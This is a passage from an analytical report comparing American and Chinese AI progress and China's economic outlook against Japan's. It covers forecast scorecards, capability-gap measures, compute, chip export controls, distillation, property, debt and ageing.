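In its plan, the Chinese government ranked China second in the world in AI papers and patents, and first in recognising speech and images. But it admitted that China lacked original results in basic theory, advanced chips and enough leading researchers. Its goals were fairly cautious as worded in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), but Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made them sound much bolder when he summarised them at a conference in November 2017.

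| Year | The government's goal | Core AI industry | Schmidt's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AI "in step with globally advanced levels" | Over 150 billion yuan | "they will have caught up" |
| 2025 | "some technologies and applications achieve a world-leading level" | Over 400 billion yuan | "they will be better than us" |
| 2030 | "the world's primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion yuan | "they will dominate the industries of AI" |

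The Chinese government wanted to lead in some technologies by 2025, and Eric Schmidt overstated this as a plan to beat America outright. He told the audience he was describing Beijing's plan, but the press reported it as his own prediction, as in Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017).

Asked later in the session about the next five years, Schmidt gave his own forecast. He expected America's lead to continue while China caught up very quickly (CNAS, *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security*, 2017). By late 2022 the two countries would be "at the same level, possibly", but he found it "hard to see how China would have passed us" by then. Like the people who raised earlier alarms, he also wanted his government to act, with a national AI strategy, more money for research and easier immigration for scientists.

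Lee, an investor who had once run Google's business in China, published *AI Superpowers* in 2018. Reviewers gave different dates for its forecast of a Chinese lead in AI. Chandler (2018), in *How China’s Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*, wrote that Lee expected China to overtake America within a decade. Xing (2018), in *A tale of two tech giants*, wrote that he expected a slight Chinese lead within five years. *The Four Waves of AI as Described by Kai-Fu Lee* applies the five-year forecast only to "internet AI", the systems that learn from people's clicks what to show them next. Lee thought the two countries were level in internet AI in 2018 and that China's larger supply of data would give it a slight edge.

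### How the forecasts turned out

| Forecast | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government: in step with advanced levels | 2020 | Too vague to score |
| Schmidt: possibly level with America | Late 2022 | Too early, though hedged |
| Schmidt: China not yet ahead | Late 2022 | Right |
| Lee, according to Xing: slight lead in AI | 2023 | Wrong |
| Lee: slight edge in internet AI | 2023 | Arguable |
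| Chinese government: some technologies world-leading | 2025 | Met, but easy |
| Schmidt, according to the headline: China ahead | 2025 | Wrong |
| Lee, according to Chandler: China overtakes | 2028 | Open |
| Chinese government: the primary centre of AI innovation | 2030 | Open |

The verdicts on which country leads overall rest mainly on data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models. It finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States.

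The government's goal for 2025 was easy to meet because, by the government's own account, China already led in speech and image recognition in 2017. By 2025 China also led in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Alibaba's best open-weight model of that year scored 145 on Epoch AI's index of ability, and OpenAI's scored 140. The goals for the size of the industry do have thresholds, but whether China met them depends on which companies count as "core" AI industry.

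According to Xing, Lee thought America was at least ten years ahead in fundamental research, but that this would matter little because academics publish their results. That was reasonable in 2018, but the leading American companies have since become secretive about how their best models work. Modern language models also learn mostly from text that companies in any country can collect, so China's huge number of app users helped less than he expected. His argument was stronger for internet AI, where he cited the news app Toutiao as a strong Chinese company. Its owner, ByteDance, also built TikTok.

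### Why measures of the gap disagree

The capability gap is the time Chinese models take to match the best American ones, or the difference in their test scores. Epoch AI puts the average since 2023 at seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. Its index combines results from many benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. Turning a difference in scores into months also requires knowing how fast the leader is improving:

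lag in months = difference in scores / leader's monthly gain

In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, scored 145.1. The best American score had risen by about 1.25 points a month since March, so Kimi was about seven months behind. At the slower average pace since March 2023, the lag would be ten months. Kimi's score has a margin of error of about two points either way, which could lengthen or shorten the lag by a month or two.

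CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, similarly estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a new Chinese open-weight model, was about eight months behind the frontier. The tests covered five areas, and DeepSeek's results were close to those of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, according to Digital Today. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a shorter gap of four months, estimated by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Neither organisation is neutral, since CAISI belongs to one of the rival governments and Mozilla campaigns for open software. But both estimates fall within the range that Epoch AI found, and a different choice of tests could easily account for the difference.

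Stanford's 2026 AI Index gives a much smaller gap, of 2.7%, because it uses ratings based on what people prefer. People see answers from two models and choose the better one. The ratings work like those in chess:

chance that the higher-rated model wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d / 400))

Here d is the difference in ratings. If the best model had a rating of 1,500, a gap of 2.7% would be about 40 points, and people would prefer its answers about 56% of the time. People also preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini, its smaller and cheaper version, about 56% of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet those two models are almost six points apart on Epoch AI's index, or about five months of progress at the pace of 2025. Preference ratings make gaps look small because most questions people ask are easy enough for either model to answer well.

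Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, measures how far Chinese AI models trail US models in performance. The gap averaged 10 to 15% over the year before June 2026, then fell from 9% in May to a record low of 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). One reason was GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai. It reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model carries out long programming tasks on its own.

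### Kimi K3 and the second half of 2026

On 17 July 2026 Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The company called it the world's largest open-weight model and said it came close to Fable, Anthropic's leading model, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). Analysts quoted in Shen's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) thought the model could narrow the gap to "weeks".

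British and American government testers then examined Kimi K3's hacking ability and found a far larger gap. It scored 32.2% on the ExploitBench benchmark, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. The hardest part was making the attacked computer run any code the attacker chose. American models managed this in 20 of the 41 tasks and Kimi K3 in none. Moonshot may not have trained the model for hacking, so the result is weak evidence about its other abilities. But it shows that a model can come close to the leaders on general tests and still be far behind in an ability governments care about.

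Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 23 October. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that, on an index of progress across successive models, it matched an earlier American model within 93 days. On a separate index, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, it scored 46 to 47 and at times ranked fourth in the world, but was 11 to 12 points behind the leaders. That is about 20% below their score, several times the gap Bloomberg Intelligence reported in June, but the percentages come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap has grown.

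The gap between the United States and China is largely the lead that a few American companies have over everyone else, including other American companies that struggle to keep up. Amazon could buy as many advanced chips as it could afford, but it still took 177 days to match Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to EconoTimes.

The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. A company's lag is smallest on the day it releases a model and grows until it releases the next one. Suppose a Chinese company is three months behind at each release and releases a major model every six months. Its lag will vary between three and nine months and average six. If it releases a model only once a year, still three months behind each time, its lag will average nine months and reach fifteen. Several Chinese companies release models at different times, so the national gap varies less. But headlines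 about the gap tend to appear just after an impressive launch, when it is smallest.

All these figures compare models that companies have announced or released, and the leading American companies have stronger ones they keep to themselves. Anthropic offered its Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) judged Mythos to be about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. According to The Straits Times, the American government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models a month before Kimi K3 appeared. Newer versions of Fable are now on sale. If American companies hold back their best models three months longer than Chinese companies do, the real gap is three months wider than the public one. China's Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi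 K3.1 Pro twelve days after announcing it.

### Computing power and other inputs

America's clearest advantage is in computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and MiniMax combined. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI outspent them by even more. But the amount of computing that goes into a model is a poor guide to its quality. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of that amount, some speculative, in trillions of trillions of calculations.

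| Model | Country | Released | Training calculations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | United States | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4 | 139 |
| Grok 3 | United States | February 2025 | 350 | 139 |
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | 15 | 145 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4 | 145 |

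Kimi K2 Thinking took about a fifth as much computing to train as GPT-4 and scored far higher, because training methods and data had improved so much in between. Elon Musk's company xAI used almost 90 times as much computing for Grok 3 as DeepSeek did for R1, and the two models got the same score. OpenAI used about 16 times as much for GPT-5 as Moonshot did for Kimi K2 Thinking, and GPT-5 scored about five points higher. Training is also only part of the computing that companies need. They use most of their computing power for experiments, and they need more to serve their customers.

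America also leads in investment. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that American companies were spending more on data centres than was spent on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at their peaks. Some of these centres will cost tens of billions of dollars each and hold millions of chips. China generates more than twice as much electricity as America, so its companies are more likely to run short of chips than of power.

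The gap in talent is smaller. Chinese companies have developed important methods, including DeepSeek's techniques for reducing the memory a model uses and for training it to reason. But junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for Chinese prices, American pay is about twice as high. Most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there. America also drew on foreign talent when it stayed ahead of Japan in software.

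In its 2017 plan, the Chinese government hoped to gain most from the adoption of AI. It wanted AI-related industries to produce more than 5 trillion yuan in 2025, over twelve times its target for the AI industry itself. This fits Ding's theory that countries gain most from using a technology widely. Cheap open-weight models should help, because a factory or hospital can run one on its own computers and adapt it. Chinese models are also among the most popular on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. But most people who use Claude don't go through OpenRouter, so its figures exaggerate the Chinese share. Many of the developers who choose Chinese models there are also outside China, so the figures don't measure adoption within China.

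### What export controls restrict

Since October 2022 the American government has required licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the controls as tightening "in fits and starts". In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have extended licensing to the whole world. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but repealed most of it only in November 2026.

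The controls depended on where a chip was located, so Chinese companies could legally rent the same chips in other countries over the internet. In November 2026, the export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), announced a rule to stop this. Anyone who supplies advanced American chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know the centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries.

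The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives about 15,800 units. The limit is therefore about 750 H100s, or 330 of the newer B200s. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports the same figures. At 40% of their 8-bit speed, 750 H100s would take almost three months to train a model like Kimi K2 Thinking. Kimi K3 is almost three times as large and would take much longer. Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing the work among linked data centres, because the rule counts them together.

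Morrison Foerster adds that exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is an American company. The US government believed that chips were reaching China through these countries. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence.

### Whether the controls have worked

The average lag of seven months since 2023 seems to suggest that the controls have achieved little, but it doesn't show what strict controls would do, because Chinese companies had access to many American chips throughout that time. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary, *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is about a million chips if each needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and the rest of its server. Chinese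 companies rented other chips legally. Cornelißen, citing the technology news site The Information, writes that Nvidia chips outside China were crucial in developing Kimi K3.

The new rule may provide a better test. Z.ai had already postponed GLM-5.5 from November to the end of the year, and people familiar with its plans said the restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or later. At Moonshot, the time between major models could double from six months to a year if the company lost all its computing power abroad, which would delay Kimi K4 until the middle of 2027. These accounts come from unnamed insiders, and a company that is late for other reasons might prefer to blame the restrictions. American companies have also made it harder to train rival models on their own models' answers, which Cornelißen mentions as another cause of delay.

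The rule also has costs for America's suppliers and allies. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers had delayed or cancelled by early December. The firm expects Chinese companies to respond by training their models at home and running them abroad.

Strict controls could hold China back until it can make enough good chips itself. Chinese chipmakers can't buy the Dutch machines that print the finest circuits. They can print fine patterns in several steps on older machines, but each extra step takes time and can add defects. Chinese makers of AI chips therefore struggle to get a high share of working chips from each wafer, a strength that helped Japan win the memory market in the 1980s. Epoch AI thinks China will find it hard to increase production quickly in the next two or three years but will have a better chance of catching up after that.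 Controls also give Chinese AI companies a strong reason to buy Chinese chips, much as China's list of approved battery makers once gave carmakers a reason to buy Chinese batteries. Strict controls may therefore slow Chinese AI in the 2020s and help Chinese chipmakers in the 2030s.

### How followers catch up

A company with a tenth of its rival's computing power has to get more out of each calculation to keep up. Epoch AI examines three ways to do this: inventing better methods, copying the rival's methods, and training on answers from the rival's models.

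Of these, only better methods could put a follower ahead. A shortage of chips may help, because it gives a company more reason to try risky ideas that would save computing power. But testing an idea at large scale takes a lot of computing power, which favours the leaders. American companies made most of the major advances, including the Transformer (the design behind nearly all modern language models) and the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

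Followers can copy methods quickly once they know something is possible. Within seven months, a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, although the company had published few details. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. DeepSeek trained one of them, R1, with perhaps a tenth of the computing power OpenAI had used. But a copy still takes time to train, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. Zhipu AI and MiniMax use much more computing power on experiments than on training their final models, which suggests copying saves them less than one might expect.

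Followers seem to save the most through distillation, which means asking the leading model many questions and training their own model to give similar answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (pieces of words). Researchers have transferred much of R1's reasoning ability to other models with only about 4 billion tokens.

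Distillation can teach a small model a narrow skill well, but a small model has less room for knowledge. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on a test of competition mathematics and 71.5% on difficult science questions. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on R1's answers scored 94.3% and 62.1%. One with 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9% in mathematics but only 33.8% in science, where guessing gives 25%. This difference may also explain why followers do better on well-known benchmarks than in general use.

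Epoch AI concludes that distillation could make up for having several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. It acknowledges that the evidence for this is patchy. It also assumes that followers can use the leader's best models. American companies can weaken distillation by keeping those models private or by blocking customers who collect answers in bulk, though both measures reduce their sales.

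### Whether a lead in AI compounds

The opposing argument is that AI differs from cars or memory chips because it can help improve itself. If models speed up AI research, the leading company will get better models sooner and can use them to speed up its research again. A company with more chips can also run more copies of its models. Epoch AI thought in April 2026 that this effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and that it would probably become much larger within a few years. The gap in ability could then widen even if the gap in computing power stayed the same.

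The gap is usually measured in months, which could miss this change. Suppose the leader improves by one point a month and the follower repeats each step six months later, so it is six points behind. If AI then triples the leader's speed, the gap will grow to 18 points within six months, although the follower will still be only six months behind.

But Chinese companies benefit from the same effect. Once they match a model that speeds up research, their own research speeds up too, and open-weight models make this help available to everyone. The lead becomes permanent only if the follower falls further behind at each step. That could happen if AI systems that do research, like human researchers, need large experiments to test their ideas, because the company with the most chips can run the most experiments. It is less likely if most gains come from ideas that others can copy. The argument therefore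 depends largely on computing power, which in turn depends on how well the export controls work.

The evidence from 2026 is inconclusive. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI said early in the year that the gap might be "actually widening", but by summer his company's model had topped a coding ranking and helped bring Bloomberg Intelligence's measure to a record low. In the same months, the American models did more than twice as well as Kimi K3 at hacking. Followers may be keeping up in the abilities that benchmarks cover well while falling behind in newer ones, which appear first in the leaders' strongest models.

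### Forecasts for the next few years

Several dated forecasts are still open:

| Published | Forecaster | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Chinese government | China the primary centre of AI innovation | 2030 |
| 2018 | Lee, according to Chandler | China overtakes America in AI | 2028 |
| April 2026 | Epoch AI | The gap is unlikely to narrow much | 2028 or 2029 |
| October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | China ahead in 8 of 17 industries, with AI leadership shared | 2030 |
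| November 2026 | Insiders quoted in the press | Kimi K4 only in mid-2027 if Moonshot loses computing power abroad | 2027 |

Epoch AI's forecast is the easiest to check because Epoch publishes a measure of the gap. Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, both released after the forecast, are some evidence against it, but the new limits on renting chips make it more likely to come true. Lee's date now looks too early, because China would have to take the lead in about two years with less access to foreign chips than it had when Moonshot built Kimi K3.

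Bloomberg Intelligence expects China to lead in just under half of the industries it examined, but does not expect either country to lead alone in AI. This forecast is more moderate than those of 2017 and 2018, and easier to defend. It is also harder to prove wrong, because the lead is arguably shared already. American companies have the best models, and Chinese companies have many of the best open-weight ones. A stricter test would be whether a Chinese model takes first place on Epoch AI's index by 2030. No Chinese model did so between 2023 and the end of 2025.

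## Why earlier challengers fell short, and whether the same conditions hold for China

The Soviet Union fell short because its productivity stopped growing. Japan fell short because it had too few people to match America's output, went through a property crash and then made poor use of computers. China has some of these handicaps but not others.

| Measure | Japan, about 1990 | China, about 2026 |
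|---|---|---|
| Population relative to America's | Half | Just over four times |
| Output per head relative to America's, at PPP | 80% | About a third |
| Total output relative to America's, at market exchange rates | 60% (1991) | 66% |
| Total output relative to America's, at PPP | 42% (1992) | 134% |
| Working-age population | Growing until the mid-1990s | Shrinking since 2014 |
| People aged 65 and over per 100 aged 15 to 64 | 17 | 22 |
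| Public debt, including hidden local debt, as a share of GDP | 62% (1991) | 95% (2022) |
| Share of world manufacturing | About 18% | 29% (2023) |
| Research spending as a share of GDP | Just under 3% | About 2.7% (2024) |
| Relation to America | Treaty ally under American protection | Military rival |

### Population and room to catch up

Japan had 123.6 million people in 1990, according to its Statistics Bureau, about half as many as America. To have the largest economy, it would have needed to produce about twice as much per person as America did. Its output per person was already 80% of America's at PPP, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Why We Shouldn’t Invoke Japan’s “Lost Decade” as China’s Future*, and it had few foreign methods left to copy. By 2002 the gap in output per person was wider than it had been in 1980 (World Economic Forum, 2016).

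China can have the largest economy without being rich. It has 1.405 billion people and produces about $15,300 per head at market exchange rates. If that rose to about $23,200, its economy would be as large as America's is now, and Poland and Greece already produce more than that per head. Chinese companies can also still gain a great deal from methods that richer countries use. *Will China’s economy follow the same path as Japan’s?* (2025), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, calls this room for catch-up growth the main difference between China and Japan.

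But room to catch up doesn't guarantee that a country will. The Soviet Union had plenty of it in 1961 and made little use of it. China has done far better, but the IMF's *People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026) projects that its growth will slow from 5% in 2025 to 3.4% in 2030, because the workforce is shrinking, new investment brings lower returns and productivity is rising more slowly. Adam Slater of Oxford Economics told Leahy and Lewis (2026) that analysts used to chart China growing by 7, 8 or even 10% a year for another two decades, but now talk of 3% within ten years (*Sindrome giapponese*, a Financial Times article in Italian translation).

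Asia Times' *China is not turning Japanese* (2024) objects that Japan is the exception among countries that grew this way. South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore followed similar models, and none stagnated for decades. All four started far behind Japan and now have higher output per head than Japan at PPP, so they are a useful guide to what a country can do while catching up. But they were small enough to export most of what they made without upsetting the rest of the world, and they had good access to American markets and technology. China already makes more than a quarter of the world's manufactured goods and has lost some of that access.

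### The property slump

Japan's growth collapsed after a bubble in land and shares left companies and banks with debts they couldn't repay. China's economy relied even more on investment than Japan's had. In Japan, investment reached 36% of the economy in 1991, and consumption never rose much above 52%, according to the LSE's *Is China turning Japanese* (2023). In China, household consumption is about 40%, and investment was still 39% of GDP in 2025, after four years of falling property sales. An estimate published in The Asset, a financial magazine, put homebuilding's share of China's economy in 2020 at about one and a half times its share of Japan's in 1990. It also put Chinese households' losses from falling property prices at a year of national output.

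The Chinese government helped start the housing slump. In August 2020 it set limits on developers' borrowing, known as the "three red lines", to make the industry safer. The market began to decline in mid-2021. According to the IMF, housing investment fell from 12.3% of GDP in 2020 to 6.1% in 2025, and the unsold homes would have taken 30 months to sell.

By October 2026 prices were falling more slowly. New homes cost 0.1% less than a year earlier in the four largest cities, 2% less in 31 second-tier cities and 3.6% less in 35 smaller ones, according to Xinhua's *Major Chinese cities continue to see narrowed home price declines in October* (2026). The number of unsold new homes had fallen for eight months in a row. Resale prices fell further, by 0.4%, 4.1% and 5.0% in the same groups of cities, according to the statistics bureau's note *国家统计局城市司高级统计师杨彩芳解读2026年10月份商品住宅销售价格变动情况统计数据* (杨, 2026).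 Shanghai's prices were rising again, but resale prices rose from September to October in only seven of the 70 cities. The slump may be ending in the richest cities, but it continues elsewhere.

Even if prices keep falling, homebuilding can't hold back growth as much as it has. Its share of the economy fell by about 6 percentage points in five years, and another fall of that size would mean China built no homes at all. Weak prices could still do harm, because families who feel poorer spend less and local governments earn less from selling land.

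### Debt and falling prices

China's total debt, excluding that of banks, rose from 272% of GDP in 2020 to 313% in 2025, on IMF figures. Falling prices made the increase worse, because they reduced the income from which borrowers repay:

new debt ratio = old debt ratio × (1 + growth of debt) / (1 + growth of output in yuan)

In 2025 the debt of China's companies, households and governments grew by 8.6%, while real output grew by 5%. Because prices fell by 1%, output measured in yuan grew by only 3.9%, and the ratio of debt to output rose from 299% to 313%. If prices had risen by 2% and borrowing had been the same, the ratio would have reached only about 303%, so falling prices explain about ten points of the fourteen-point rise.

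China's public debt is also higher than Japan's was. According to Kanebridge News' *Is China’s Economic Predicament as Bad as Japan’s?*, J.P. Morgan put it at 95% of GDP in 2022, including local governments' off-the-books borrowing, compared with 62% in Japan in 1991. The IMF, which counts borrowing more broadly, puts it at 127% in 2025. Japan's lower debt gave it more room to borrow during its slump, which it did.

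China's economy-wide price level then began to rise. Anadolu Agency's *Fitch* reports that it was 1.6% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year before, the first increase since early 2023. In the third quarter, output grew by 4.5% after inflation and about 6% before adjusting for it, according to Caixin's figures in *China’s Third-Quarter GDP Growth Edges Up to 4.5%* (Yu, 2026). The gap implies that prices were again higher than a year before. On the strictest definition, China's deflation is over, so it is no longer a similarity to Japan.

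However, energy accounts for much of the recovery in prices. Factory prices rose by 5.7% in the year to October, led by coal and oil, which the war against Iran had made more expensive. Consumer prices rose by only 0.7%. Petrol contributed 0.63 percentage points of that and computers, phones and storage devices another 0.26, according to Xinhua's *China's consumer prices maintain mild recovery in October* (2026). Food, drink and restaurant meals lowered it by 0.48 points, which leaves only about 0.3 points for everything else households buy. Fitch, a credit-rating agency, warns that prices could start falling again unless demand at home improves.

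Leahy and Lewis describe Chinese restaurants that compete to serve a meal for less than ten yuan. Japanese restaurants also competed to offer cheap meals in the 1990s. A bowl of beef and rice at Japan's largest chain cost 400 yen at the end of 1990. The price then fell and did not return to 400 yen until 2021.

### Whether the slump will last as long as Japan's

Richard Koo, an economist at the Nomura Research Institute, attributes Japan's stagnation to a "balance sheet recession". When property prices collapse, companies and households owe more than they own, so they use their income to repay debt instead of spending it. Low interest rates help little because few people want to borrow. Some of this is happening in China. Bank loans to households shrank in August 2026 for the first time on record, according to Leahy and Lewis. Koo also sees the low yield on ten-year Chinese government bonds,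 1.7 to 1.8%, as a sign that investors see few good opportunities (Chen 2026, *Economist Richard Koo on China and Japan's shared 'battle against time'*). He notes that Japan also had strong technology companies and a large home market before its recession.

China has better defences against a banking crisis than Japan had. Its rules limited how much banks could lend to developers, so its banks had smaller direct losses than Japan's did. Crédit Agricole's *China is not 1980s Japan* adds that the government can rescue weak banks and that controls on moving money abroad protect the currency. But Chinese banks have lent heavily to the companies that local governments use to keep debt off their own books, and many of those companies are in trouble.

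These defences may also make a long slump more likely. Japan's banks didn't collapse at once either. They kept lending to companies that couldn't repay. A study by Griffin and Odaki, cited by Bruegel, found that productivity suffered because the least productive companies stayed open and too few good new ones appeared. In China, more than half of private developers are still in financial distress, but the IMF finds that very few have closed. Toshiya Tsugami, who studies the two economies at the Japan Institute of International Affairs, told Leahy and Lewis that China seems to be doing everything possible but treats only the symptoms.

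The largest difference so far is in growth. Japan grew by only about 1% a year from 1992 to 1995, whereas China's official growth was still 4.6% in the first nine months of 2026, five years after its property market turned down. Even Rhodium's much lower estimate for 2024 would put China ahead of Japan at the same stage. Part of the reason is that China has sold more abroad. Net exports contributed 1.6 percentage points of its 5% growth in 2025. Demand for goods at home is weak, with retail sales of goods up only 1.1% in the first nine months of 2026, though sales of services rose by 5%, according to Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026).

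### Ageing

Some economists consider ageing more important than the bubble in Japan's relative decline. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *What happened to Japan?* (2023) argues that Japan had few children and admitted few immigrants, so it could have kept its share of the world economy only if output per worker had grown much faster than elsewhere. It concludes that Japan has done fairly well given its smaller workforce. Ageing is a persuasive explanation for the relative decline since about 2000, but not for the crash itself.

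China's population aged and began to shrink at an earlier stage of development than Japan's did. In 1990, Japan had about 17 people aged 65 or over for every 100 of working age, based on population shares of 12.1% and 69.7% in *Japanese Economy and Labor Situation*, by the government labour institute JILPT. Zang's *Can Beijing Preserve Growth and Stability amid Rapid Demographic Change?* projects that China will have almost 22 in 2026 and more than 25 by 2029. Japan's total population began to fall almost two decades after its bubble burst, while China's began to fall in 2022, a year after its property market turned. China's income per head was then $12,850, compared with Japan's $29,080 in 1991.

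The decline is also likely to speed up. China had 7.9 million births in 2025, down from 14.7 million in 2019, according to *China's birth rate fell to a record low last year* (2026) from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute. The number of people aged 16 to 59 fell by 6.6 million in 2025, or almost 0.8%, to 851 million. Today's babies won't affect the workforce until the 2040s, which is when several forecasters expect China's economy to pass America's.

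Once China can no longer raise the share of income it invests, its growth will depend on productivity and labour. If labour shrinks by 0.8% a year and the weight of capital is 0.4, the growth equation from the Soviet case implies that productivity has to rise by about 1.9% a year just to match American growth of 2.3%. Reaching the 3.4% growth that the IMF expects in 2030 would take productivity growth of about 2.5% a year. Soviet productivity grew slightly faster than 2.5% a year in the late 1950s but not afterwards, and Chinese productivity has stagnated for a decade.

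China can soften the effect of ageing. The government has begun to raise the retirement age, which keeps more people at work. About 450 million people still live in the countryside, and many would produce more in cities, as American farm workers did in the nineteenth century. But the number of migrants working in cities grew by less than 1% in 2025, down from 2.7% in 2023. Ageing is a serious obstacle to fast growth, but it doesn't remove China's advantage in numbers. If China's population fell by a quarter, it would still be about three times America's present population.

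### Whether technology is moving away from China's strengths

Japan's lead in memory chips lost much of its value when the best profits moved to microprocessors and software. AI might similarly make China's strengths in cars, batteries and solar panels less important.

That has not happened so far. The AI boom has increased demand for electronics and electrical equipment, which China makes in huge quantities. In the first nine months of 2026 its output of industrial robots rose by 29.1% and of lithium-ion batteries by 39.5%. China also has a large software industry, which Japan lacked in the 1990s. Its output of software and information services grew by 10.4% over the same period, and its best AI models are months behind America's. China's clearest weakness is in advanced chips, and American export controls make that weakness worse.

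Bruegel suggests that China is closer to the frontier than Japan was at a comparable stage. This is true of some technologies, but Japan's overall productivity was about 95% of America's in 1991, and China's is far lower. Bruegel also cites research showing that China's productivity growth has fallen along with its economic growth, and doubts that breakthroughs in a few industries can make up for the decline. If AI brings its largest gains to ordinary service companies, as Ding's theory of diffusion implies, China could make excellent models and robots and still benefit less than America.

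Few people in 1985 expected packaged software and the internet to matter more than memory chips, and forecasters today may be just as wrong about what comes after the present boom. China's strength in so many industries protects it to some extent, but Japan was also strong in several, and its economy still fell behind.

### Defence, markets and key inputs

Japan depended for its security on the United States, the country it was supposed to overtake. American officials had written Japan's constitution, which restricted the use of force, and American troops protected the country. By the 1980s Japan had the world's third-largest military budget while spending only about 1% of its output on defence, according to figures in *From Cooperation to Competition*, Dirickson's 2020 thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School. But it had built its forces to work with America's. A Japanese government that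 defied Washington over trade therefore risked Japan's security.

China has no such reason to give way. It has nuclear weapons, its own alliances and armed forces that prepare for a possible war with America. But military rivalry with America did not help the Soviet economy. The Soviet Union spent a large share of its output on defence and had to copy American computers because it couldn't work openly with the companies that made them. An ally has to accept more pressure, but it also gets technology, investment and customers, as South Korea and Taiwan did while they were catching up.

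China relies less on American customers than it did. By December 2025 average American tariffs on Chinese goods were 23 percentage points higher than in 2024, yet China's total exports grew, because sales to Southeast Asia and elsewhere largely replaced those lost in America. But China now depends more on foreign customers overall. Its current account surplus was 3.3% of GDP in 2025, close to the 3.6% that Japan's Maekawa Commission called a danger in 1986. Because China's economy is so large, this surplus equals more than 0.5% of world GDP, and other governments are unlikely to let it grow for long. Canada and the European Union have already put tariffs on Chinese electric cars.

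Bruegel adds that China is more exposed to tariffs than Japan was. Japan built factories abroad and became the world's largest net creditor, so it could earn money there even when it exported less. China earns very little, on balance, from its investments overseas.

Each country also controls things the other needs. America restricts exports of advanced chips, while China processes most of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and many electronic parts. China threatened to restrict rare earth exports in 2025, and that October the two governments agreed to a one-year truce. America suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to more Chinese companies, and China delayed its new controls.

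Japan once had similar power. Prospect's *US-China trade relations* (2019) recalls that American cruise missiles used Japanese optical parts, and that around 1990 the head of Sony and a nationalist politician argued in *The Japan That Can Say No* that their country should use such technology as leverage. The Japanese government never did, because those missiles helped protect Japan. China's government has used its control of rare earths to make America compromise.

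### America's response

America put pressure on Japan and also tried to learn from it. In 1987 members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with a sledgehammer outside the Capitol. Around that time, Washington also pushed up the yen and signed the chip agreement. Meanwhile, American companies copied Japan's joint research. Some American writers admired Japanese business groups so much that one, a business professor, suggested merging IBM, Citicorp and Intel to create a similar group.

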